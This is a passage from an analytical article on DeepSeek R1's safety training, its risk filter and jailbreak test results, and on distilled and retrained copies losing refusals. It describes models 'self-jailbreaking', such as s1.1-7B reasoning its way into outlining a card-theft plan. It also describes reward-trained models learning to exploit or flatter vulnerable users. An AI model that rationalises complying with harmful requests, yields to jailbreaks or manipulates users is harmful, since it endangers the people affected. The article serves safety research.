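In *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, an author of a published critique of the fuller *Nature* version objects to its limited safety evaluations and to how little it reveals about the training data. Still, the September version gives outsiders enough information to estimate how small the safety stage was, which the January version did not.

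### The filter around the model

DeepSeek's own service also runs R1 with a filter, which the company calls a risk control system. After each exchange, software compares the user's message with a list of keywords common in unsafe requests. If any match, the system sends the message and R1's answer to V3 with a review prompt. V3 checks the answer against 11 written standards and lists any that the answer breaks, and the system uses this list to decide whether to withdraw the exchange.

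Many of the standards would look familiar in a US company's policy. They cover weapons, drugs, hacking, self-harm, invented private data and false medical advice. The first warns V3 about role-play and other jailbreak tricks, and says that adding a disclaimer doesn't excuse unsafe content. A few seem to reflect China's controls on online speech. Answers must comply with local laws and policies, must not explain how to get around network restrictions, and must not predict public events that could cause alarm, such as an earthquake or a stock-market crash in the next six months.

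The keyword step saves computing time because V3 reviews only some of the traffic, but a harmful request that contains none of the listed words never reaches V3. The supplement includes the full review prompt but not the keyword list.

This filter is the easiest of R1's safety components for others to copy, because the prompt is public and any capable model could replace V3. It is also the one component not included when people download R1. DeepSeek advises developers who offer R1 as a service to build something similar, with standards adjusted to their needs.

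### DeepSeek's own results

DeepSeek built its own test covering 28 categories of risk, including racial discrimination, drugs, threats to national security and academic misconduct. It wrote 20 questions per category in Chinese and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. For the jailbreak version, it randomly combined the questions with 2,232 jailbreak templates.

OpenAI's GPT-4o graded every answer as unsafe, safe or a refusal. A safe answer had to respond to the question and point out the risks. DeepSeek ranks refusals above unsafe answers but below safe ones.

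| Model | Unsafe, direct | Refused, direct | Unsafe, jailbreak | Refused, jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 without filter | 25.2% | 5.6% | 85.9% | 1.9% |
| R1 with filter | 8.5% | 27.3% | 4.3% | 87.3% |
| V3 without filter | 17.6% | 8.1% | 36.4% | 8.9% |
| V3 with filter | 5.3% | 25.4% | 2.3% | 46.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7% | 3.6% | 26.2% | 21.9% |
| o1 | 9.0% | 50.4% | 12.1% | 79.8% |
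| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 22.0% | 17.1% | 30.4% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.8% | 5.4% | 29.7% | 25.2% |

Without the filter, R1 had the highest unsafe rate in both tests. On direct questions it was only a little worse than GPT-4o, but jailbreaks raised its unsafe rate by 61 percentage points, compared with 19 for V3, the next largest rise. R1 also refused jailbreak prompts less often than direct questions, whereas every other model refused them more often. The safety training seems to have taught R1 to handle plain harmful questions moderately well but given it almost no resistance to disguised ones.

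The *Nature* paper describes R1's inherent safety as moderate and comparable to GPT-4o's. That is fair for direct questions but badly wrong for jailbreaks, where R1's unsafe rate was nearly three times GPT-4o's. DeepSeek does warn in the paper that jailbreaks can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning can make such plans more workable.

The filter lowers R1's unsafe rate under jailbreaks to 4.3%, mainly by blocking nearly everything. With the filter, safe answers fell from about 12% of the total to about 8%. That loss may be acceptable in a jailbreak test, where every question is meant to be risky. On direct questions, safe answers fell from about 69% to 64%, so the filter also blocked some answers that the judge would have accepted.

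Comparisons with the US models depend on which version of R1 is used. DeepSeek says its figures for other companies' models include any filters those companies run, so filtered R1 is the appropriate comparison for someone choosing between chat services. It had a lower unsafe rate than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both tests. For someone planning to download a model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 is the better comparison because it also has open weights. Its unsafe rate was about half of unfiltered R1's on direct questions and about a third of it under jailbreaks, so R1's weakness wasn't an inevitable result of publishing the weights or training in China.

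In the supplement, DeepSeek praises R1's handling of questions about illegal and criminal behaviour, but that conclusion holds only for the filtered system. R1's unsafe rate in that category was 6.6% with the filter and 28.9% without it.

DeepSeek wrote the questions, ran the tests and designed the filter, which may have made the filter look better than it would on unfamiliar requests. The company checked a sample of GPT-4o's grades against human judgement and found over 95% agreement. An error rate of up to 5% hardly affects a figure like 85.9%, but it is about as large as the filtered models' entire unsafe rate under jailbreaks. GPT-4o also graded an earlier version of itself, which could have biased the grades in that version's favour.

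### HarmBench and the copyright explanation

DeepSeek also reported scores on six public safety benchmarks, most of them from US groups. One consists of Anthropic's red-team prompts, which Peking University drew on for BeaverTails. Four of the results came from Stanford's HELM leaderboard, and DeepSeek ran the other two benchmarks itself. R1 scored between 94.8 and 97.5 out of 100 on five of the six. Every model in the comparison scored at least 86 on all five, so these benchmarks do little to distinguish robust models from fragile ones.

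The exception was HarmBench, a US benchmark of harmful requests.

| Model | HarmBench score without filter | With DeepSeek's filter |
|---|---|---|
| R1, reasoning and answer | 35.0 | 89.3 |
| R1, reasoning hidden | 58.0 | 96.3 |
| V3 | 67.0 | 96.0 |

The other models, tested with any filters of their own, scored between 72.7 (GPT-4o) and 84.0 (o1). DeepSeek attributes R1's low score to intellectual property questions. For instance, R1 doesn't refuse a request for the lyrics of Louis Armstrong's "What a Wonderful World", and HarmBench counts that as unsafe. DeepSeek says R1 does well in the other safety areas that the public benchmarks cover.

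Copyright can explain only part of this. HarmBench's standard set of text requests has 400 items, 100 of which concern copyright. If DeepSeek used that set, copyright failures account for at most 25 of the 65 points that R1 lost, and they cannot fully explain the 32-point gap between R1 and V3. DeepSeek's in-house results also suggest wider problems, since R1 without its filter gave unsafe answers to 28.9% of the questions about crime.

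R1's visible reasoning explains more, since hiding it raises the score by 23 points. This suggests that R1 often wrote something harmful while thinking and then left it out of the answer. The safety reward covered the reasoning too, but 400 steps of training evidently didn't eliminate the harmful content.

DeepSeek found HarmBench's usual grader, which is based on Llama 2 13B, unreliable and replaced it with GPT-4o. Its HarmBench scores are therefore comparable with each other but not with scores published elsewhere.

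Most of this evidence thus rests on US benchmarks and a US judge, although DeepSeek wrote its in-house questions in Chinese first. A US test may miss content that is illegal or offensive only in China, and may penalize a model for things that Chinese users care less about. In *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) at the state-owned telecoms company China Unicom reported significant safety weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, seven months before DeepSeek published its own results.

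### What the comparison with V3 can show

V3 is the most useful comparison for R1. DeepSeek built both models from the same base and tested them with the same questions and judge, so a difference in pre-training can't explain why R1 did worse. The cause must be the post-training or how R1 uses its reasoning.

The gap between R1 and V3 varies by topic. On DeepSeek's direct questions about discrimination, the two models had almost the same rate of unsafe answers, 19.7% for R1 and 20.3% for V3. On illegal behaviour, R1's rate was 28.9% and V3's was 17.3%. On harm to people, such as violence or invasion of privacy, R1's rate was 32.5% and V3's was 17.5%. R1 therefore did worse mainly on requests where a harmful answer tends to consist of instructions or other practical help, which a model trained to solve problems is good at producing.

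V3's advantage over R1 on direct questions almost disappears outside Chinese and English, the two languages that dominate DeepSeek's training data. DeepSeek translated its test into 50 more languages and scored the models out of 100, giving full marks for a safe answer and four-fifths for a refusal. Without the filter, V3 got 75.3 and R1 got 74.2. Applying the same scoring to the Chinese and English results gives V3 about 81 and R1 about 74. The gap may be smaller in other languages because V3 had more refusal training than R1 in Chinese and English, and little of it carried over.

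DeepSeek trained R1 from V3-Base, not from the finished V3, so learning to reason didn't wear away V3's refusals. R1 may instead have received less safety training, since DeepSeek reused only portions of V3's SFT data and mixed them with some 600,000 reasoning samples. Long reasoning could also be a weakness in itself if it gives R1 more chances to reach a justification for complying with a jailbreak. DeepSeek doesn't specify whether GPT-4o was given the reasoning when it graded the in-house test. If it was, R1's responses contained more text that could be judged unsafe.

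Safety scores for each stage would help to tell these explanations apart. DeepSeek published results on about 20 benchmarks for R1-Zero, the three intermediate versions of R1 and the final model. The last stage made R1 a better assistant, raising its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' answers to everyday requests, from 62.1 to 87.6. None of the benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. Outsiders can run such tests on R1-Zero and R1, whose weights DeepSeek released, but comparing the two would only measure the combined effect of all four stages. To measure the effect of the 400 steps of safety training, they would need the version of R1 from just before those steps, which DeepSeek has not released.

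## Models distilled from R1 and open copies of its recipe

The six smaller models that DeepSeek released with R1 come close to showing what R1's recipe produces without the safety stage. DeepSeek took Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters and ran SFT on about 800,000 samples from R1's third stage. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that DeepSeek did no reinforcement learning after that. DeepSeek therefore didn't train them with the safety reward model from R1's fourth stage.

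R1's safety stage didn't shape the distilled models' training data, because DeepSeek collected the 800,000 samples before that stage. Any refusals in the data were probably among the 200,000 general samples, some of which came from V3.

DeepSeek had a good reason to use only SFT on its distilled models. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the company also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model, which then solved 47.0% of the problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The distilled model of the same size solved 72.6%. Developers with small models and modest budgets therefore had little reason to copy R1's reinforcement-learning stages, including the one with the safety reward.

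### What the open copies set out to reproduce

Hugging Face, a US company that hosts open models, announced a public reproduction of R1 called Open-R1 in January 2025. It planned first to recreate the distilled models, then the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, and finally to take a base model through the multi-stage process. The plan included new mathematics, reasoning and coding data but didn't mention safety.

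*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) had a narrower aim, which was to find the simplest way to get strong reasoning and to make a model do better by thinking for longer. The team, mostly from US universities and Ai2, selected 1,000 of 59,000 questions for quality, difficulty and variety. Google's Gemini wrote the worked solutions, and a follow-up, s1.1, used R1's instead. Fine-tuning Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the Gemini solutions took 26 minutes on 16 chips and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when the researchers also controlled how long the model thought.

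The project's three main benchmarks all test mathematics or science. Safety was outside its scope, as it was for Open-R1. DeepSeek had released no safety data that either project could have dropped, and neither project added any of its own.

### Two explanations for unsafe copies

Tests soon showed that these models often help with harmful requests. One possible explanation is that the developers skipped the safety stage, so the models never learned to refuse reliably. Another is that the starting model already refused such requests, and reasoning training weakened its refusals.

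An experiment can show that distillation eroded a model's safety only if the starting model already refused harmful requests. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists the starting point of each of the six distilled models. Five started from base models with no post-training, and only the 70B model started from a finished assistant, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The other five may score low on safety simply because they were never trained to refuse.

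Jiang and colleagues, at three US universities, tested 13 reasoning models. The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, which covered 12. They used one set of 310 plainly harmful requests and another of 250 jailbreak prompts. Meta's Llama Guard rated the reasoning and the answer together. In a pilot, its ratings had matched human labels on 88% of responses.

| Model | Starting model | Safe, plain requests | Same, reasoning suppressed | Safe, jailbreaks | Same, reasoning suppressed |
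|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 48.8% | 92.8% |
| R1-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 89.2% |
| R1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 48.8% | 96.8% |
| R1-14B | Qwen2.5-14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 54.8% | 97.6% |
| R1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.5% | 99.7% | 57.2% | 98.8% |
| R1-70B | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 55.3% | 99.7% | 67.2% | 98.8% |
| R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | 84.7% | Not reported | 62.8% | Not reported |

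The results for plain requests are consistent with the distilled models being less safe because they lacked R1's safety stage. R1 gave safe responses to these requests far more often than any of the distilled models. On jailbreaks, R1 did slightly worse than the distilled R1-70B, which is consistent with R1's weakness against jailbreaks in DeepSeek's own tests. But R1 is nearly ten times the size of the largest distilled model and has a different base model. Safety also tends to rise with size among the distilled models, so the missing stage may explain only part of the gap on plain requests.

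The results with reasoning suppressed are harder to explain by omission. Jiang and colleagues inserted an empty reasoning section so that the model had to answer at once. Nearly all the responses to plain requests became safe, even from models that began without refusal training. Across the R1 family, 36.5% of the final answers to plain requests were unsafe when judged separately from the reasoning, so the improvement isn't just due to Llama Guard having less text to flag.

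The distilled models probably did learn to refuse, most likely from the 200,000 general samples. That would mean DeepSeek's reused V3 data contained refusals after all. The models may also have learned some of this from web pages in the Qwen and Llama pre-training data. A short, useless answer would count as safe too, so the columns may overstate how often the models refused. Even so, these models seem to have had a tendency to refuse that did not carry over once they started to reason.

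### Llama 3.3 before and after distillation

R1-70B is the one distilled model that allows a real before-and-after comparison. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, compared it with the original Llama 3.3. They used 5,694 prompts based on government rules and company policies, 377 requests for help with cyberattacks, 500 requests to run malicious code, and 200 conversations in which the model was told to trick a simulated victim by email. The table gives the percentage of responses that GPT-4o graded as safe.

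| Model | Rules and policies | Cyberattacks | Malicious code | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52.9 | 27.1 | 70.4 | 4.0 |
| R1-70B | 46.0 | 22.3 | 43.2 | 0.0 |
| V3 | 38.8 | 14.6 | 82.2 | 0.0 |
| R1 | 51.6 | 7.4 | 49.6 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini | 70.1 | 80.9 | 95.4 | 95.0 |

R1-70B was less safe than Llama 3.3 on all four measures. The 27-point gap on malicious code is large, and the 7-point gap on rules and policies is too big to be chance with so many prompts. The other two gaps are small enough that they could be chance. Results also varied by category, with R1-70B doing more than 20 points worse in some, such as security risks, but 11 points better on hate and toxicity.

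When R1-70B and Llama 3.3 both gave an unsafe answer to the same policy prompt, R1-70B's was usually more useful to the person asking. Distillation therefore increased the harm both by weakening refusals and by making the unsafe answers more competent. On 250 harmless prompts that sound risky, R1-70B fully complied with 94.8%, slightly less than Llama 3.3's 96.8%, so distillation didn't make the model more willing to answer everything.

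Jiang and colleagues also compared the two models, using 350 pairs of responses. GPT-4o favoured Llama 3.3 in 45.7% of them and R1-70B in 32.3%. R1-70B won 76.6% of comparisons with the Llama 3.1 base model, so it seems to have kept part of the safety training that Meta gave Llama 3.3. Both studies support partial erosion of that training.

The table is less clear about R1 and V3. R1 was safer than V3 on rules and policies but less safe on cyberattacks and malicious code. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) found R1 less safe overall, as DeepSeek had. These comparisons can't show whether further training eroded V3's safety, because R1 didn't start from the finished V3.

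### The same models in Chinese

The results differ in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) follows up the group's earlier China Unicom study by testing all six distilled models on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese safety benchmark. One part uses multiple-choice questions to test whether a model can recognize risky content. The other uses risky questions to measure how often the model refuses, how often it responsibly offers positive guidance, and how often it says something harmful.

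| Model | Risks recognized | Refused | Responsible | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six Instruct models, average | 76.2% | 60.7% | 55.6% | 5.6% |
| Six distilled models, average | 74.0% | 59.4% | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 87.4% | 52.5% | 50.3% | 6.9% |
| R1-70B | 82.6% | 55.1% | 53.8% | 3.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that distillation damages safety, but their average results are mixed. The distilled models recognized fewer risks and gave fewer responsible responses, yet their rate of harmful responses fell by nearly half. The clearest damage was on questions about discrimination, which all six models refused less often. Qwen2.5-14B declined most consistently. Its accuracy at recognizing risks dropped from 91.6% to 81.9%, and its rate of harmful responses rose from zero to 1.3%.

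The paper gives the Instruct version as the starting point for every distilled model, which conflicts with the list in *SafeChain*. If that list is correct, five of the six comparisons are between models trained separately from the same base model, one by Alibaba or Meta as an assistant and the other by DeepSeek as a reasoning model. Such a comparison shows which version is safer to use but can't show that distillation removed any safety training.

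The 70B model is again the exception, refusing more often in Chinese after distillation. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Llama's pre-training included little Chinese and that DeepSeek's samples helped it understand the questions. If they are right, DeepSeek's training weakened Llama's refusals in English, which Meta had trained well, but improved its less well-trained refusals in Chinese. But the two studies used very different questions, so language may not be the only reason their results differ.

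### A thousand harmless examples

The s1 models are a cleaner test of erosion because they started from an assistant that already refused harmful requests. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2026), Yong and Bach, at Brown University in the US, tested nine models, including three s1.1 models. The others included R1-distilled models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini-reasoning and one of Nvidia's Nemotron models. They gave each model 313 harmful requests, and GPT-5 graded the final answers.

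The reasoning models gave harmful answers 60% to 95% of the time, compared with less than 5% for the models without reasoning training. The reasoning models' rates are high partly because the grading was strict, and an otherwise unhelpful answer counted as harmful if it contained even one useful detail. But the same standard applied to both groups, so strict grading can't explain the gap.

Omission can't explain the s1.1 results either. Qwen2.5-Instruct already refused nearly all of these requests, but no longer did after SFT on 1,000 solutions to science, mathematics and puzzle questions.

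Yong and Bach found that the models could still recognise harmful requests. When asked to classify the requests, the three reasoning models they checked labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. But the models often came up with reasons to comply, which Yong and Bach call self-jailbreaking. Asked how to steal customers' card details from a shop, s1.1-7B wrote that this was a serious crime, then that the user might be a security professional, and went on to outline a plan. Yong and Bach didn't find common self-jailbreaking phrases, such as "maybe the user", in the s1.1 training data.

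To find out how this happens, the researchers looked for two patterns in the model's internal activity, one linked to compliance and the other to perceived harmfulness. Reasoning training made s1.1-7B's compliance score higher even before the model started its response. During the reasoning, each excuse raised compliance further and lowered perceived harmfulness.

They then tested whether the excuses were the cause. In 102 cases, they rewound the model to just before an excuse and had it write a different sentence. On average, the excuses had raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9, while the replacements lowered compliance by 0.2 and raised harmfulness by 0.1. Artificially strengthening the harmfulness pattern after an excuse also brought refusals back.

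This account fits the finding that distilled models become safer when they can't reason, since they then can't generate justifications for complying. But it doesn't explain every failure, because self-jailbreaking appeared in only about 20% to 60% of the successful harmful requests. Reasoning can also lead a model back to a refusal. When Jiang and colleagues forced R1-70B to reason for longer than usual, its share of safe responses to plain requests rose from 55.3% to 86.9%.

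### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

The s1.1 and R1-distilled models all learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the method behind R1-Zero, may do less damage to safety. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), at Amazon's cloud division and Duke University in the US, tested this in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They measured how often Qwen models gave harmful answers before and after each kind of training, using five sets of harmful prompts. The results below are for the largest set, 1,000 prompts from Peking University's BeaverTails.

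| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1-32B) | 9.9% | 50.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO on mathematics | 62.6% | 52.6% |

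The first three rows share a starting model, so they are the best available evidence on the choice of method. SFT did far more damage than GRPO. Averaged over all models and prompt sets, SFT raised the rate of harmful answers by about 25 percentage points, while reinforcement learning lowered it by about 3.

Cho and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards maintains safety is slightly too generous. Their average includes models such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which rarely refused before the training and happened to improve. The 32B assistant, which had refused more often, gave harmful answers to BeaverTails prompts about 6 points more often after GRPO, a larger change than chance would normally produce with 1,000 prompts. Its results on the four smaller sets barely changed. GRPO may therefore have done a small amount of damage.

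Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in the bottom row, is the model that Jiang and colleagues give as the starting point for R1-7B. It gave harmful answers to most of these prompts before any reasoning training, so R1-7B's poor safety can be explained without assuming that this training made the model less safe.

Cho and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Suppose that a model can answer a prompt by several reasoning paths. For each path r, let s(r) be the chance of a safe answer and g(r) the chance of earning the reward. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded paths more common, in proportion to w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), where β again sets the strength of the drift penalty. If training reaches its optimum, the average safety changes by

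Cov(s, w) / E[w]

where the covariance and the average run over the starting model's paths. If safe paths are neither more nor less likely to earn the reward, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

The experiments are much better evidence than the proof. The proof is valid, but it treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model's solutions and refusals share parameters. It therefore leaves out the spillover from one to the other, which is what needs explaining. The formula also offers little protection when the covariance isn't zero. With β at 0.001, as in the 32B experiment, the optimum multiplies the odds of a path that always earns the reward, relative to one that never does, by e^1000.

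Yong and Bach report that self-jailbreaking also occurs in models trained only with reinforcement learning, but their evidence is thin. They name two such models, Nemotron and UniReason. Nvidia trained Nemotron from an R1-distilled model, so its refusals may already have been weak. They list UniReason's starting point only as Qwen3, without specifying whether that version had refusal training.

### Whether earlier safety training survives reinforcement learning

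GRPO may do less damage than SFT partly because the model learns only from its own answers, not from a teacher's. If the model almost never writes harmful answers because of its safety training, GRPO has almost none to reward.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) tests this idea harder than mathematics training does. The researchers, at two Dutch universities, trained 11 chat models from Chinese and US companies with GRPO. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Another model simulated the users and scored their satisfaction. Half the users preferred harmful responses, such as encouragement to start smoking. A model could also satisfy these users safely, for example by asking thoughtful questions, so it did not have to be harmful to earn reward.

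When the model played a life coach, earlier safety training remained largely effective in the larger models. The correlation between size and harmful behaviour was −0.84. The researchers then repeated the training on two 7-billion-parameter base models, one Llama and one Qwen. Both learned to exploit vulnerable users, while chat models of the same size showed little or no such behaviour. The protection therefore came from post-training and not from size alone, but post-training includes more than safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of safety training.

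The result reversed when the model was a general assistant giving advice or a partner in political discussion. In these settings, larger models became more harmful, with correlations between size and harm of +0.81 and +0.72. Larger models were better at noticing which users wanted approval and giving it to them. Telling the advice model that it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm.

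Earlier safety training can therefore survive later reinforcement learning, depending on the reward and the setting. Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a model's initial safety was a poor predictor of how long that safety would last. Three Qwen models, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, began with no measurable tendency to exploit vulnerable users, but the smallest later became worse than much smaller models. A lab that tests a model only before reinforcement learning could miss this decline.

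These rewards came from simulated users, whereas most copies of R1's recipe reward correct answers in mathematics and code. Rewarding correct answers does not encourage flattery, so the results of Cho and colleagues are a better guide to those copies. Both studies used short training runs on small or medium-sized models, so the effect of much longer runs is uncertain.

### Repairing the copies

Adding safety data to the training set can reverse much of the loss in safety. Yong and Bach retrained s1.1-7B from its Qwen starting point, adding 50 examples of reasoning about harmful requests from the STAR-1 dataset to the original 1,000 examples. The rate of harmful answers to plain requests fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, with no loss on mathematics or science tests. For a Llama model, the rate fell from 81.7% to 8.1%.

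The repaired s1.1-7B still made excuses in about 37% of its safe answers, but then refused anyway. It was weaker against jailbreaks, giving harmful answers to 19.7% of the prompts in a large and varied collection. Using all 1,000 STAR-1 examples helped the Llama model only slightly, which suggests that jailbreak resistance needs different data and not just more.

Jiang and colleagues tried to make already distilled models safer with further training and found that the results depended on the form of the training data. They built two sets of 40,000 examples from the same prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote ordinary answers for one set, and R1-70B wrote answers with full reasoning for the other, which Llama Guard screened for safety. The ordinary answers raised R1-7B's share of safe responses to plain requests from 36.4% to 95.2%, but its score on a coding benchmark fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. The reasoned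 answers kept the coding score at 39.6% but raised the share of safe responses only to 53.4%. A lab that copies R1's recipe and adds safety data written for ordinary chat models may therefore lose much of the model's reasoning ability.

China Unicom applied supervised fine-tuning to all six distilled models and R1 itself, using about 50,000 samples that mixed safety instructions with worked reasoning. On the Chinese benchmark, the distilled models' average refusal rate rose from 59.4% to 66.9%, and their rate of harmful responses halved to 1.6%. Both results are better than those of the Instruct models. Coding scores fell by 0.3 to 4.1 points, while mathematics and science scores rose or fell only slightly. China Unicom published the new weights, so later users can start from models that include the missing safety training.

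None of the three teams reported testing its repaired models for over-refusal. The models' reasoning scores show that they can still solve problems, but not whether they now refuse harmless questions about medicines, chemicals or computer security.

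## Microsoft, Perplexity and Huawei: new safety data for the same R1 weights

In 2025 Perplexity, Microsoft and Huawei each trained R1 further to change which requests it refuses, starting from the 671-billion-parameter weights that DeepSeek had published. The groups that copied R1's recipe had to apply it to another model, usually a Qwen or a Llama. The three companies inherited whatever refusals DeepSeek had trained into R1's weights, but not the safety data, labelling guidelines or reward model behind them.

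### Two kinds of refusal in R1

In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) divide refusals into two kinds. "Global censorship" covers requests that nearly all developers' models decline, such as instructions for making explosives. "Local censorship" covers requests that one model declines because of its own developer's policies or political setting. To isolate local censorship in R1, they collected questions on topics censored in China and discarded any that at least one of three US models flagged as unsafe. R1 blocked about 10,030 of the remaining questions. In 97.3% of these cases, it skipped its reasoning and gave a stock answer favourable to China rather than openly refusing.

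The two kinds of refusal are easy to confuse. Naseh and colleagues first tried an existing set of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics, but OpenAI's o3-mini declined about 83% of them too. Many were harmful requests in a political setting. A developer who trained R1 to answer every prompt in that set would also weaken its refusals of harmful requests.

Both kinds of refusal may come from the same stage of R1's training. When Naseh and colleagues put their 10,030 questions to the six distilled models, none blocked more than 0.3% of them. Those models learned from the same 800,000 samples that R1 was trained on in its third stage, so R1 probably picked up most of its political refusals in the fourth, where DeepSeek used the safety reward model. If so, DeepSeek's unpublished guidelines counted some political answers as unsafe. This inference is tentative because the distilled models have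 different base models from R1, and because Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, found that the distilled 70B model refused a wide range of political topics.

### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity, a US company that runs an AI search engine, released R1 1776 in February 2025. The only aim stated in its model card, *R1 1776*, was to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship while keeping R1's reasoning ability. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, human experts identified around 300 topics that are censored in China, and Perplexity built a multilingual classifier to detect text about them. Perplexity used it to select 40,000 prompts and fine-tuned R1 on curated question-answer pairs.

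The model card mentions no harm-related training and no test on harmful requests. Perplexity tested the model on more than 1,000 questions about sensitive topics in several languages, and human annotators and AI judges measured how often it evaded the question. The company also tested mathematics and reasoning. On this evidence, Perplexity did not change how R1 was trained to handle harmful requests.

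That doesn't guarantee the training to refuse harmful requests survived. Yong and Bach found that 1,000 harmless reasoning examples were enough to remove most of a Qwen model's refusals, and Perplexity used far more data.

The training worked on political questions. Naseh and colleagues used Perplexity's paid interface and found that R1 1776 answered all 10,030 questions that R1 had blocked.

Rager and colleagues audited a smaller R1 1776, built on the distilled 70B model, and got mixed results. They made the model begin a list of forbidden topics, then tried six requests on each topic it named. They counted a topic as refused if the model declined at least half of the requests. They tested the model at full precision and in an 8-bit version, which stores each parameter with fewer bits to use less memory. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of political topics, and the full-precision version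 refused none of those ten.

Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision model but was serving the 8-bit one to customers. Fine-tuning often changes parameters only slightly, so rounding them to 8 bits may have undone some of Perplexity's changes. The company had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

The 8-bit version also refused requests about weapons, self-harm, fraud and most of the other harmful topics in the audit. It answered requests about drugs and academic dishonesty, which the distilled R1 refused. Rager and colleagues don't give separate harm results for the full-precision version, so rounding might have restored some of these refusals too.

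### Microsoft's MAI-DS-R1

Microsoft wanted R1 to answer the blocked questions and to refuse harmful requests more often. The fuller of its two model cards, *MAI-DS-R1*, describes two sets of training data. Microsoft developed the first, about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where R1 had shown bias. The second was 110,000 safety and non-compliance examples from the fine-tuning data that Ai2 published with Tülu 3.

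In Tülu 3's safety data, "non-compliance" covers more than harmful requests. Rager and colleagues count 36 topics, including malicious uses, privacy and misinformation, but also incomplete requests and questions that treat the model as a person.

Microsoft kept the questions from both Ai2 sets but replaced the answers, using R1 to write new reasoning and final answers. Peking University had similarly paired new answers with Anthropic's red-team prompts. Microsoft had a practical reason to replace Ai2's answers, because Tülu 3 is not a reasoning model and its answers don't include long worked reasoning. Jiang and colleagues had found that safety training on ordinary chat answers badly damaged a distilled R1 model's coding.

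R1 was an odd choice for writing the answers, though, because by default it would have evaded most of the political questions and complied with many of the harmful ones. A model trained on those answers would have behaved much like R1. Microsoft almost certainly gave R1 special instructions or threw out the answers it didn't want, but neither card describes such a step. The harmful questions used to train MAI-DS-R1 therefore came from Ai2's data, while Microsoft decided what counted as a good answer, using rules it hasn't published.

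Microsoft tested MAI-DS-R1, R1 and R1 1776 on 3,300 prompts about blocked topics in 11 languages. R1 answered 30.7% of them, R1 1776 answered 99.1% and MAI-DS-R1 answered 99.3%, a difference of about seven prompts between the last two. Those two differed more on Microsoft's internal 0-to-4 measure of whether an answer addresses the question. R1 scored 1.68, R1 1776 2.76 and MAI-DS-R1 3.62.

Microsoft mistakenly reverses this result in the summaries of both cards, writing that MAI-DS-R1 "blocked 99.3% of samples". But the results table in the fuller card labels the same figure "% uncensored", and Microsoft defines the measure as the share of previously blocked samples that the model now answers.

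The new training did little or no harm to the models' abilities. MAI-DS-R1 scored 87.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 86.7% for R1, and the two tied at 73.3% on AIME. On one coding test, the score rose from 53.1% for R1 to 63.2% for MAI-DS-R1, but Microsoft capped the length of answers, so MAI-DS-R1 may have done better only because it reasoned more briefly. R1 1776 also mostly matched R1, but on school mathematics problems in Chinese it scored 79.6% against R1's 88.0%, so Perplexity's claim that its model performs on par with R1 is a little too strong.

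### How the three models handled harmful requests

Microsoft also gave R1, R1 1776 and MAI-DS-R1 320 requests from HarmBench. The table shows how often each model produced the harmful content requested.

| Type of request | R1 | R1 1776 | MAI-DS-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 75.0% | 78.7% | 26.3% |
| Cybercrime | 51.9% | 50.0% | 38.5% |
| Misinformation | 50.0% | 64.8% | 31.5% |
| Chemical and biological | 35.7% | 42.9% | 14.3% |
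| Illegal activities | 18.9% | 17.0% | 1.9% |
| All 320, final answer | 44.1% | 48.1% | 20.9% |
| All 320, reasoning | 39.4% | 32.5% | 13.4% |

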